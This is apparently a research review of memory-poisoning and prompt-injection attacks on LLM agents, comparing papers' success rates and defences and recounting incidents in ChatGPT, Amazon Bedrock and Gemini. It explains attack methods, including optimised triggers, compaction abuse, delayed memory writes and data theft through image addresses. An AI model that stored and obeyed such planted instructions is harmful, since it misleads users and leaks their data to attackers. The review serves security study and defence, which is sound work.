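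The agent now has a record with the malicious reasoning, but the query in it still contains the added text. This text looks suspicious and makes the record harder to retrieve, because the agent searches by comparing queries. The attacker solves both problems with progressive shortening, which means asking the question again several times and removing a little more of the added text each time. The agent retrieves its records of the longer versions as examples and imitates them, so it keeps producing the same reasoning with less and less prompting. The last record contains only the innocent question and the malicious reasoning.

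| Task | Model | Injection success (ISR) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

MIMIC-III and eICU are collections of real hospital data. The injection rate is above 95% in all six rows. Attack success averages 76.8% but exceeds 70% in only three of them. Dong and colleagues calculate attack success over all victim queries, whether or not the agent retrieved a poisoned record, so it corresponds to total success (ASR-T). *MEMSAD*'s projection for MINJA therefore counts retrieval failures twice.

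The injection rate is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the malicious reasoning. The health-record and question-answering agents then stored this reasoning automatically. The shopping agent stores only results that the user approves, which offers little protection when the user is the attacker and can approve the malicious result.

These rates also reflect how heavily the stores were poisoned. For each pair of patients, drugs or products, the attacker sent 15 attack queries, each in several versions, while other users sent 50 benign ones. The attacker therefore sent more than a fifth of all queries, whereas AgentPoison's planted entries made up less than 0.3% of its store. None of the 50 benign queries concerned the patient, drug or product under attack, so the store held little or no genuine information to contradict the poisoned records.

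When Dong and colleagues raised the number of benign queries from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell much less on eICU, from 95.6% to 88.9%, and hardly at all in the shopping test with GPT-4o. They suggest that benign records can easily displace poisoned ones on MIMIC-III because its queries are short and similar across patients.

### What legitimate records change

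*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) tested MINJA on a health-record agent with and without correct answers already in its store. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved three records per query. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama, which is close to Dong and colleagues' result for MIMIC-III. When six legitimate records were added before the attack, its success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Four of these records were general health queries, and two were different questions about the victim patient.

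Sending four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference. Retrieving more records did.

| Store before the attack | Retrieval depth (k) | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Legitimate records seem to help partly by displacing poisoned ones. At k = 3, two correct records about the right patient leave room for only one other. Correct records evidently also help after retrieval, by giving the model something else to imitate. In the last row, the attack added four records to the six legitimate ones, so a retrieval depth of ten apparently brought the entire store into the prompt and displaced none of the poisoned records. GPT-4o-mini still followed them in only 38% of trials, compared with 62% when it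 had no legitimate records. The results for Llama point the same way. Sunil and colleagues report that at k = 3 it accepted about 99% of the injections but never acted on them.

However, the study was small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the indication prompt. Some of the rates must come from fewer than 50 trials, since 6.67% of 50 is not a whole number. The agent also retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By that measure, a short question about the right patient is closer to the victim query than one with extra text and a second patient number. Dong and colleagues used embeddings, which may not favour the legitimate records as much.

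Sunil and colleagues infer that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. But millions of records about other people might add little protection for a patient who is new to the system. In their experiment, two of the six legitimate records concerned the victim patient, and these were the most likely to compete with the poisoned ones. The attacker in the re-test also sent only two or four attack queries, compared with 15 in the original, and could have sent more without special access.

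### InjecMEM: a single message

MINJA takes a series of queries, but *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one message, which the agent stores with its reply. The first part of the message, the anchor, makes the record look relevant to a whole topic. If the topic is health, the anchor mentions many of the symptoms, illnesses and treatments that people ask about. The record's embedding then lies near the middle of the topic, close to the embeddings of many different questions. The second part is a short command that makes the model give a fixed answer whenever the record is in the prompt.

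The command is harder to design than the anchor, because the attacker doesn't know what else the agent will retrieve or where in the prompt the record will appear. Tian and colleagues generate a range of imitation prompts of different lengths and insert the command at different places in each. They then change its tokens step by step to minimise

$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{(i,p)}\left[-\log P\left(y^*\mid C_{i,p}(c)\right)\right],$$

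where c is the command, C_{i,p}(c) is imitation prompt i with the command at position p, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The average over prompts and positions keeps the command from depending on one particular context. It was crucial in their tests. Plain instructions never worked, and neither did a command optimised for a single fixed prompt.

The main test of InjecMEM used MemoryOS, a memory system that sorts conversations by topic, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent's model. The agent retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5% of queries on the topic and gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, so the attack succeeded for 35.6% of queries. On MemGPT, with the same command, the rates were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%. *MEMSAD*'s template-based version of InjecMEM had a retrieval rate of only 7%.

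The conditions also helped the original attack, because Tian and colleagues added only conversations on other subjects after the injection, so few new records competed with the poisoned one on its own topic. Its retrieval rate still fell with use, from about 61% for the first query on the topic to about 35% over the first fifty.

The attacker needs only one message, but also needs the full weights of the agent's model to compute the command. Tian and colleagues tested only open models, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. A command for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still worked on a fine-tuned version of it in 75.6% of retrievals, but never on the 3-billion or 14-billion version. Optimising one command on two small Qwen models together raised the rates on those two versions to 36.8% and 64.2%. Commands did not transfer to another family. One tuned on Qwen and Mistral had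 no effect on Llama, but three separate commands in a row worked on all three models. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly which open model the agent uses, and these results give no reason to expect the attack to work on a closed model.

InjecMEM also depends on the memory system storing the message as written. Tian and colleagues leave systems that rewrite their entries to future work.

### MemPoison: surviving a selective memory

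In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for such systems and tested it on A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem, a similar memory component for agents built with the LangChain framework. All three use a language model to decide what to keep and how to word it. Wang and colleagues identify three ways this defeats an attack like AgentPoison. The model may drop the trigger because it seems irrelevant, store the trigger and the harmful content as separate facts, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches.

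Their tests also help to explain why AgentPoison had a zero retrieval rate on Mem0 in *MEMSAD*. Mem0 may never have stored the entries, or it may have stored them in a form that the trigger no longer matched. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation and found both problems, in proportions that depended on the agent. On a medical and a financial agent, Mem0 kept both trigger and content in only 7% and 1% of attempts, respectively. On a personal assistant it kept them in 57% of attempts, but the poisoned entry ranked first for only 3% of triggered queries.

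MemPoison makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise. It puts this name and the harmful content into one sentence in which each depends on the other, so that the model has reason to store them as a single fact. To find the name, the attacker first looks for replacement tokens that a name-recognition model accepts, and then picks the ones that give the best embeddings. As in AgentPoison, triggered texts should be close together and far from benign ones. The measure of distance from benign clusters differs slightly, though:

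$$L_{\text{iso}}=\frac{1}{BN}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;\delta-\|e_i-c_n\|\right),$$

where e₁ to e_B are the embeddings of a batch of triggered texts. The penalty drops to zero once a text is at least δ away from a cluster, so the search gains nothing by pushing it further.

Each test started with 2,000 benign entries and added a single poisoned one through a single exchange with the agent.

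| Total success on triggered queries | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemPoison | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.91–0.95 |
| MINJA | 0.11–0.26 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.03–0.14 |
| AgentPoison | 0.06–0.31 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.02 |

The ranges cover the personal, medical and financial agents. The attack needed the sentence that ties the trigger to the content. When Wang and colleagues only placed the same trigger next to the content, the attack never succeeded on Mem0. Three-token triggers worked best, because single tokens were not distinctive enough and the memory system tended to paraphrase longer triggers.

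Newer agent models offered little protection against the attack, which had a success rate of 0.95 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.85 with GPT-5.4 and 0.88 with Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or the victim's text encoder. Triggers tuned on one encoder also worked with others.

Like AgentPoison, MemPoison needs the victim's query to contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise, or choose a phrase that the victim is likely to use anyway. They don't show how often either would happen. MINJA only needs the query to mention the patient or product in question. Because of this difference, the table compares how well the attacks survive a selective memory, but not how dangerous they are overall.

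### MemIncept: several harmless-looking queries

MINJA's indication prompts and InjecMEM's commands can look suspicious to a person or a filter. *MemIncept* (ICML 2026) describes a trade-off between how much an injection changes an agent's behaviour and how benign it looks. Its attack spreads the influence over a set of queries that each look ordinary. The agent stores them all, and when it later retrieves several together, they bias its decision in a way that none would alone.

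An evolutionary search finds the set by repeatedly varying the queries and keeping the better ones. A forward pass favors sets that together lead the agent to the attacker's desired outcome. A backward pass favors queries similar to those victims are likely to send, because the records have no effect unless the agent retrieves them. The attacker doesn't need to see the agent's internals.

According to the paper's abstract, success rates were comparable to those of openly malicious injections, and both automated filters and human reviewers had difficulty spotting the queries. The idea fits with the results for MemMorph, where three different kinds of evidence persuaded agents more often than three of the same kind. But a set of entries that work together needs several of the k places in the prompt, whereas a single poisoned entry needs only one, so legitimate records on the same topic could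 break up the set more easily.

### Whose memory an attacker can reach

An attacker with write access to a store can poison it, even if it serves only one user. Karamchandani and colleagues list a compromised plugin, a malicious insider and a memory shared between agents as possible ways to get this access. An attacker who only talks to the agent can affect another person's sessions only if both people's conversations are saved to the same store. If each user has a separate store, the poisoned entry is saved only in the attacker's own.

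Dong and colleagues defend assuming a shared store by pointing to agents that learn from all their users' completed tasks, because one person's history provides too few examples. One of their illustrations, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is less convincing, because letting a company learn from saved memories is different from letting another user's agent retrieve them. They note that if stores are separate, an attacker could still take over the victim's account.

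Sunil and colleagues give the more plausible example of a hospital where doctors and nurses use one agent and benefit from each other's queries. Wang and colleagues mention assistants in workplace chat programs such as Slack, where one agent serves a whole channel and remembers what its members write. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence what such an agent later tells the others.

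Separate stores do not stop an attacker who gets the victim's own agent to read the poisoned text. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a compromised email tool that returns a message containing the injection. The agent saves the text to the victim's memory, where it remains even after the tool is repaired.

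## Attacks through documents, web pages and tool results

The attacker with the least access can only publish a web page, send an email or edit a shared file, and wait for the agent to read it during ordinary work. They can't see the memory store, query the agent or choose what the victim will ask later.

### From untrusted text to trusted memory

Dash and colleagues trace these attacks to nine weaknesses in the model, the system prompt and the surrounding software. Each weakness exposes at least one of the four write channels: explicit commands, standing policies, compaction, and the conversion of completed tasks into procedures.

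| Where | Weakness | Channels exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Can't reliably tell instructions from data | Commands |
| Model | Loses track of which source supplied which text | Policies, compaction |
| System prompt | Vague rules about what to save | Policies |
| System prompt | Compaction instructions that ignore the source | Compaction |
| Software | No check between the decision to save and storage | Commands, policies, compaction |
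| Software | One context window for text from all sources | Commands, policies, compaction |
| Software | Outside text can trigger compaction by its length | Compaction |
| Software | No check on new procedures | Procedures |
| Software | Automatic refinement builds on harmful steps | Procedures |

Compaction can easily erase the source of a claim. For example, an agent might read on a supplier's web page that customers should now pay into a new account. During the session, this claim appears in a tool result next to the page's address. When the context window fills up, the agent condenses the session into a short summary. Its instructions typically require the important points but not their sources, so the summary may state as fact that the supplier has a new account. The next session has only the summary, so even a careful model can't tell whether the user, a colleague or a stranger supplied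 the claim.

Attackers can encourage this by repeating a claim across several sources, in the same words or in different ones, because a summarising model tends to treat repeated claims as important. They can also use a long payload to fill the context window and trigger compaction while the false claim is still there.

Some agents revise a stored procedure after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound. A harmful step can pass this check, and later steps may come to depend on it, which makes it harder to remove.

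### Six kinds of payload

Dash and colleagues also built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. In each case, the agent first carries out a task, such as reading email or running code, with a payload hidden in the material. A language model then checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a second session, the agent receives a related request, and the test records whether its behaviour reflects the planted entry.

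The experiments tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often each agent stored the payload and how often a stored payload influenced the second session.

| Payload | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influence once stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: influence once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
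| Command that waits for a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Fake record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that becomes a harmful procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

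The benchmark's average attack success rate (ASR) of 50.46% is the mean of the two agents' storage rates. It counts only writes to memory, so it isn't the chance that an attack works. Multiplying each payload's two rates and then averaging the products gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

The agents' designs explain much of this gap. HERMES saves liberally and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry reaches the model without a search. OpenClaw saves less and reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. A stored payload could therefore fail on OpenClaw because the agent never retrieved it or because the agent retrieved it and ignored it, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these cases.

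The results come from a single model. The email, Slack and web tests put the payload in a block that the agent was told to treat as untrusted, instead of delivering it through a real tool call. That warning may have lowered the rates.

Planting the fake record of a past success resembles MemoryGraft, an attack by Srivastava and He (2025) that poisons an agent's record of its experiences. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object that Srivastava and He evaluated the attack on their own agent instead of on established memory systems.

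### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a single document can make an assistant store a fabricated fact about its user. The fact might be a preference for a certain brand, or a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain server. The attack uses a reusable template, which can carry any false memory and fit into any document. The attacker's aim is

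$$\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{d,m,U'}\left[I_{\text{inj}}\,I_{\text{ret}}\,I_{\text{use}}\right],$$

where P is the template, d the document around it, m the false memory and U′ the victim query. Each I is 1 if the attack passes that stage (writing, retrieval or use) and 0 if it fails, so only attacks that pass all three count.

The search for the template focused on getting the false memory written to the agent's memory. A language model proposed versions and analysed why they failed, while a smaller model stood in for the victim. A separate step could reword the false memory to bring its embedding closer to likely queries. The search did not use any of the six models in the main test.

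That test paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of the memories, 500 concerned the assistant's conversational behaviour and the user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 concerned actions such as tool use. In one set-up the model selected what to save, and in the other a separate memory manager did.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
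|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: stored by model | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Behaviour: stored by manager | 80.4% | 75.0% | 13.6% | 54.2% | 78.8% | 86.4% |
| Actions: stored by model | 97.0% | 91.5% | 6.5% | 67.0% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Actions: stored by manager | 61.5% | 46.5% | 5.5% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Behaviour: used once retrieved | 42% | 54% | 69% | 83% | 78% | 85% |
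| Actions: used once retrieved | 83% | 79% | 60% | 89% | 82% | 80% |

The last two rows cover only later requests related to the false memory. GPT-5.5's storage rate of 99.8%, the highest in the table, depends heavily on the attack's wording. An older method, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, achieved 4.2% in the same conditions. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories in a different set-up, where the researchers gave it a rival assistant's document format and memory tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted the action memories in other set-ups, which suggests that its training accounts for some of its resistance.

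The researchers then opened a new session without the document. The memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Models most often acted on false memories that looked like useful background to the task, because they could do so while still appearing to do what the user had asked.

*Hidden in Memory* describes its widely quoted range of 60% to 89% for attacker-intended actions in three different ways. The range is a share of successful retrievals in the preprint's abstract, a share of successful injections in the conference abstract, and a retrieval rate in the introduction. The detailed results support the first description, because the last row of the table gives this range for action memories after they were retrieved on related requests. As a share of successful injections, the range would be only slightly lower, about 56%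 to 85%, because the manager retrieved nearly all of these memories.

The range leaves out more important failures because it excludes every attempt in which the assistant stored nothing. It also excludes unrelated requests, for which the rate was 6% to 17% even after retrieval. Over the whole path from document to behaviour, success on related requests was 3% to 66% for actions and 41% to 74% for behaviour. The 3% is presumably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored few of the action memories.

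Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat websites, and 22 to 24 of the 25 planted the memory on each site. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that real products have this weakness but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general.

### One altered tool result, five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems using the same agent model. The agent completes a series of office, travel, banking or Slack tasks, one per session. The attacker acts only once, appending a payload to one tool result in the first session. The benchmark tracks the payload through the later sessions.

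In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a plain payload, and the second is for a payload that a language model improved over several rounds using feedback from trial runs with the same memory system. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
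| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

The storage and retrieval rates count fragments of the payload, so they can be higher than rates that count only the full instruction. Graphiti stores almost everything but returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the exact payload, but the facts that reached the agent omitted it. A-MEM searches its notes on whole sessions, and Memora can follow a link from a fact back to the original episode, so more of the attacker's text returns to the prompt.

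The improved payloads were also harder to notice at first, so someone who watched only the first session would underestimate the attack. With plain payloads, agents pursued the attacker's goal more often in the session where they read the text than in later tasks. With improved payloads, they pursued it more often in later tasks on all five systems. On A-MEM, the agent acted on the payload at once in 19% of runs but in 44% of later tasks. Trojan Hippo, another attack of this kind, also relies on a payload that stays inactive in memory at first.

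Poisoned entries also multiplied when agents saved new records that repeated them. With the improved payloads, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these copies.

Repetition can also come from the attacker. In Zombie Agents, malicious web pages get a search agent to store instructions that affect its later behavior. According to Torres and colleagues, the attack on agents with a searchable store needs hundreds of copies of the same payload, so a system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

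In a harder test, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 earlier conversations before the attack and mixed tasks from all four areas. The agent then pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system. The highest rate was on Memora, where the attack affected 45% of runs.

Letta changed the most. When its memory started empty, it kept returning the poison even after more than 30 further tasks, apparently because the payload had entered the block that stays in the prompt permanently. Its retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8% when its memory already held the earlier conversations, and the poison affected none of its later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing entries influenced what Letta moved into that block.

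### Optimising one text for the whole path

In PipePoison, the attack by Zang and colleagues, the attacker tests each draft of the text on local copies of an agent with an invented memory store, and scores it from 0 to 1 on writing (w), retrieval (r) and use (u). The scores give three losses:

$$\ell_w=1-w,\qquad \ell_r=w(1-r),\qquad \ell_u=wr(1-u).$$

The losses add up to 1 − wru, so each one is the share of the overall shortfall that arises at its stage. The attacker revises only the parts of the brief that concern the stage with the largest loss. Suppose a draft has w = 0.4 and r = 0. The writing loss is 0.6 and the retrieval loss is 0.4, so the attacker works on writing first, even though retrieval has the lower score. Once w reaches 0.9, the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, and the attacker turns to retrieval. In one test, the success rate was 73% with this rule and 52% when the attacker always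 fixed the stage with the lowest score.

Zang and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems. They put 1,000 benign entries in each store, including the correct answers to the test questions. The results below are averages over the twelve combinations when the attacker's local copy matched the victim's set-up.

| Attack | Stored with its harmful meaning | Retrieved | Changed behaviour |
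|---|---|---|---|
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| MINJA | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Zombie Agents | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |

Retrieval rates exceed storage rates because they count any entry derived from the attacker's text, even one that has lost the harmful part. The last column measures end-to-end success. Without poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. Zang and colleagues adapted the rival attacks to this set-up, so the originals might do better. "Sleeper" is probably the attack from *Hidden in Memory*, and GhostWriter is the attack by Torres and colleagues.

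An attacker who publishes a web page usually doesn't know which agents will read it. PipePoison therefore tunes one text on three local set-ups at once, giving more weight to those where the text does badly. The text worked in 63% to 64% of cases on combinations of framework and memory system not used in the tuning, and in 73% to 74% with a new language model and text encoder. When everything was new, it worked in 58% to 64%. Without the weighting, success on new set-ups was 41% to 45%.

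Tuning an attack too closely to one set-up makes it transfer less well to others. When Zang and colleagues required a higher score before tuning stopped, the success rate rose from 73% to 91% on a matching set-up but fell from 67–69% to 46–58% on unfamiliar ones. Knowing the victim's software therefore helps an attacker but isn't essential.

The attack's success rate also depended on ordinary features of the set-up. The main test delivered the attacker's text as one of three items in a tool result. With ten items, the success rate fell to between 47% and 52%, mostly because the agent stored the text less often. When the agent retrieved one memory entry instead of five, the rate was 34% to 39%. It was still 59% to 69% when the memory store was tripled to 3,000 entries.

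### Filters, and the cost of a stricter memory

A memory-poisoning payload arrives in the same way as a prompt injection, so a filter for prompt injections might also stop it. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on MPBench. They call a payload strong-signal if it contains recognisable patterns such as commands or conspicuous repetition, and weak-signal if it reads like ordinary content.

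| Filter | Poisoned inputs caught (TPR) | Benign inputs flagged (FPR) | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

DataFilter did worse than guessing, because it flagged benign inputs more often than poisoned ones. PromptArmor, which prompts a large language model to look for injections, did best but missed more than half of the weak-signal payloads. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection rate for weak-signal payloads to 46.7%, but it detected slightly fewer strong-signal payloads and its false positive rate rose to 5.3%.

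Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with GhostWriter, which reaches an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations. They wrote each of 16 attacks as a direct order and again as a polite request or false statement of fact. PromptArmor, running on a different model, caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the reworded versions. DataFilter caught no attacks in either form.

Without a defence, five memory systems running on four models stored about 98% of GhostWriter's gentler payloads. The attack then succeeded in about 60% of cases. Torres and colleagues define this rate as activation after retrieval but also discuss it as overall success, so the denominator is uncertain. The memory stores held only 32 events from a simulated working week, so few other entries competed with the planted one.

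Their defence, AM-Sentry, checks entries before storage and again at retrieval. In the middle of its three storage policies, a language model scores each candidate on its future utility (u), the reliability of its information (r), its type (t) and how clearly its origin is known (o). Fixed formulas then compute

$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o),$$

and the policy admits the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) from an untrusted email (o = 0.2) has V = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. But if the model classes the same text as a workflow (t = 0.7), V is 0.56, which is low enough to pass. Contact details (t = 0.1) score just 0.08, although a false email address for a colleague is Torres and colleagues' own leading example of the attack. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this policy admitted at least 70% of the poisoned entries.

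Under the strictest policy, one model applies a seven-item checklist that includes the risk of changing the agent's behaviour, and a second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of poisoned entries with three of the four models tested, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, which had trouble following the format. When the check at retrieval was added, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% of the time on Llama.

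The measured loss of usefulness was small. On A-MEM, most models scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower on a 0-to-1 scale that compares their answers with reference answers, and they still chose the right tools about as often. Llama lost more with each stricter policy because it also blocked legitimate entries, and ExpeL, which learns from records of past tasks, performed worse too. The test used only 32 simulated events, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would forget over months of use. The strictest policy also needs two extra model calls for each candidate entry.

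The attackers in AM-Sentry's tests didn't know about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their automatically written, stricter system prompt cut Kimi K2.6's storage rate for behaviour memories from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when they searched for a template again with this defence in place. The prompt's protection also depended on the model, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero under the same prompt.

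PipePoison succeeded in 41% to 66% of cases against eight defences it had not been tuned on, compared with 67% to 73% without a defence. The most effective defence, a memory system that detects and reconciles contradictory entries, reduced the attack's success rate to between 41% and 48%. Labelling memories from tools as untrusted left retrieval almost unchanged but reduced the success rate to between 51% and 56%.

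### Why the rates differ so much

All of these studies found that outside text could enter an agent's memory and affect later sessions. In those that compared wordings, plausible statements passed filters more easily than explicit commands. Attack success rates ranged from zero to more than 70%, and memory size explains only part of this variation. PipePoison succeeded in 73% of cases with 1,000 benign entries in memory, while plain payloads in MemoryDojo affected at most 21% of later tasks when memory started empty.

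Much of that difference comes from the choice of later requests. Zang and colleagues ask questions on the subject that the attacker prepared for, so their rate describes the danger to a user who returns to that subject. MemoryDojo counts every later task, which shows how much of an agent's work the attack disturbs. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both kinds of request with the same memories and found that retrieval dropped from above 90% on the attacker's subject to below 20% on other subjects.

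Selective writing to memory helps mainly against text that hasn't been tuned to get past it. Mem0 stored the plain payload in 61% of MemoryDojo's runs, far less often than the other four systems, but tuning raised this to 77%. In tests by Zang and colleagues, Mem0 stored PipePoison's text in 75% to 81% of cases, about as often as the other systems tested. The choice of model can matter more. When the models controlled their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the action memories and GPT-5.4 stored 97%.

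Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make a memory useful, such as saving liberally and returning entries automatically, also make it easier to poison, but they compared only two agents, which differ in many other ways. MemoryDojo offers some independent support. In its test with 50 earlier conversations, A-MEM and Memora were best at answering questions about those conversations, with 77% and 75% correct, and the attack also affected the most tasks on these two systems. The pattern doesn't hold among the other three, since Mem0 had the worst recall of the five but was easier to poison than Graphiti or Letta.

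## Demonstrations and incidents in products people use

Security researchers had been planting false memories in commercial assistants since 2024, before Pulipaka and colleagues did so through three public chat websites. Most of the researchers' write-ups describe a single successful attack on their own account or machine, which shows that an attack is possible but gives no success rate. There is much less evidence of attempts on other people, and most of it concerns companies that plant recommendations for their own products.

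### Planted memories that leak data

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could use prompt injection to add false memories to ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later he sent a demonstration that used a planted memory to steal data. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains how the attack worked.

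The victim only had to open an untrusted website or document in ChatGPT. Instructions in the text made ChatGPT save a memory, which contained further instructions to add an image to its replies and include the conversation in the image's web address. The image could be invisible. When the app loaded it, the app sent the address, including the conversation, to the attacker's server. ChatGPT applied the memory in every new chat, so later conversations leaked too.

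OpenAI had known since April 2023 that images could leak data this way. In December 2023 it added a check on image addresses, but only to the web version, and the macOS and Android apps came out the next year with the same weakness. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked the leak in the macOS app, but, as Rehberger warned, a website or document could still add arbitrary memories. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which ChatGPT again saved instructions from a shared file, and from then on leaked data before answering each question.

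A similar leak is possible in agents that companies build for themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated one in October 2025 in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The team attacked a travel chatbot it had built for the purpose with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating such agents. The chatbot used Bedrock's default templates, and the team left the optional security filter, Bedrock Guardrails, off.

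The attacker has to persuade the victim to give the chatbot a link. Unit 42 used a link to a guide to national parks with hidden text at the bottom. At the end of each session, Bedrock has a model summarise the transcript, including any web pages the chatbot fetched, and stores the summary in memory. Unit 42 formatted the hidden text so that part of it appeared to be outside the transcript, among the summariser's instructions. The chatbot's reply to the user looked normal because the text targeted the summary, not the live conversation. The stored summary then listed the attacker's instructions as one of the session's goals.

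When the victim returned in a later session to book a trip, Bedrock placed this summary among the agent's system instructions. The agent made the booking, then sent the details to the attacker by encoding them in a web address and opening it with its page-reading tool. The attack affected only one victim because each user had a separate memory. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, so it could have continued for a long time.

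Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Guardrails. Unit 42 agreed that this would stop the specific attack, but reported no test with the filter on. It said the weakness lay in language models generally, not in Bedrock. Even if the filter catches this page, it may miss a more mildly worded one, as the filters that Torres and colleagues tested mostly did.

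### Attacks that need the user's cooperation

Google had already partly protected Gemini against such writes by generally keeping it from using sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processes untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user replied with a common word such as "yes". The summary ended with a question that invited this reply. When he answered, Gemini treated the save as his own request. It stored that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and repeated the false age when he asked about it.

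This attack only works if the user brings in the document and keeps chatting. Gemini also shows a notice with a link to the saved information when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could delete the false entry straight away. Google received the report in December 2024 and rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, but did not rule out a fix. Rehberger objected that the harm to an individual user could still be significant.

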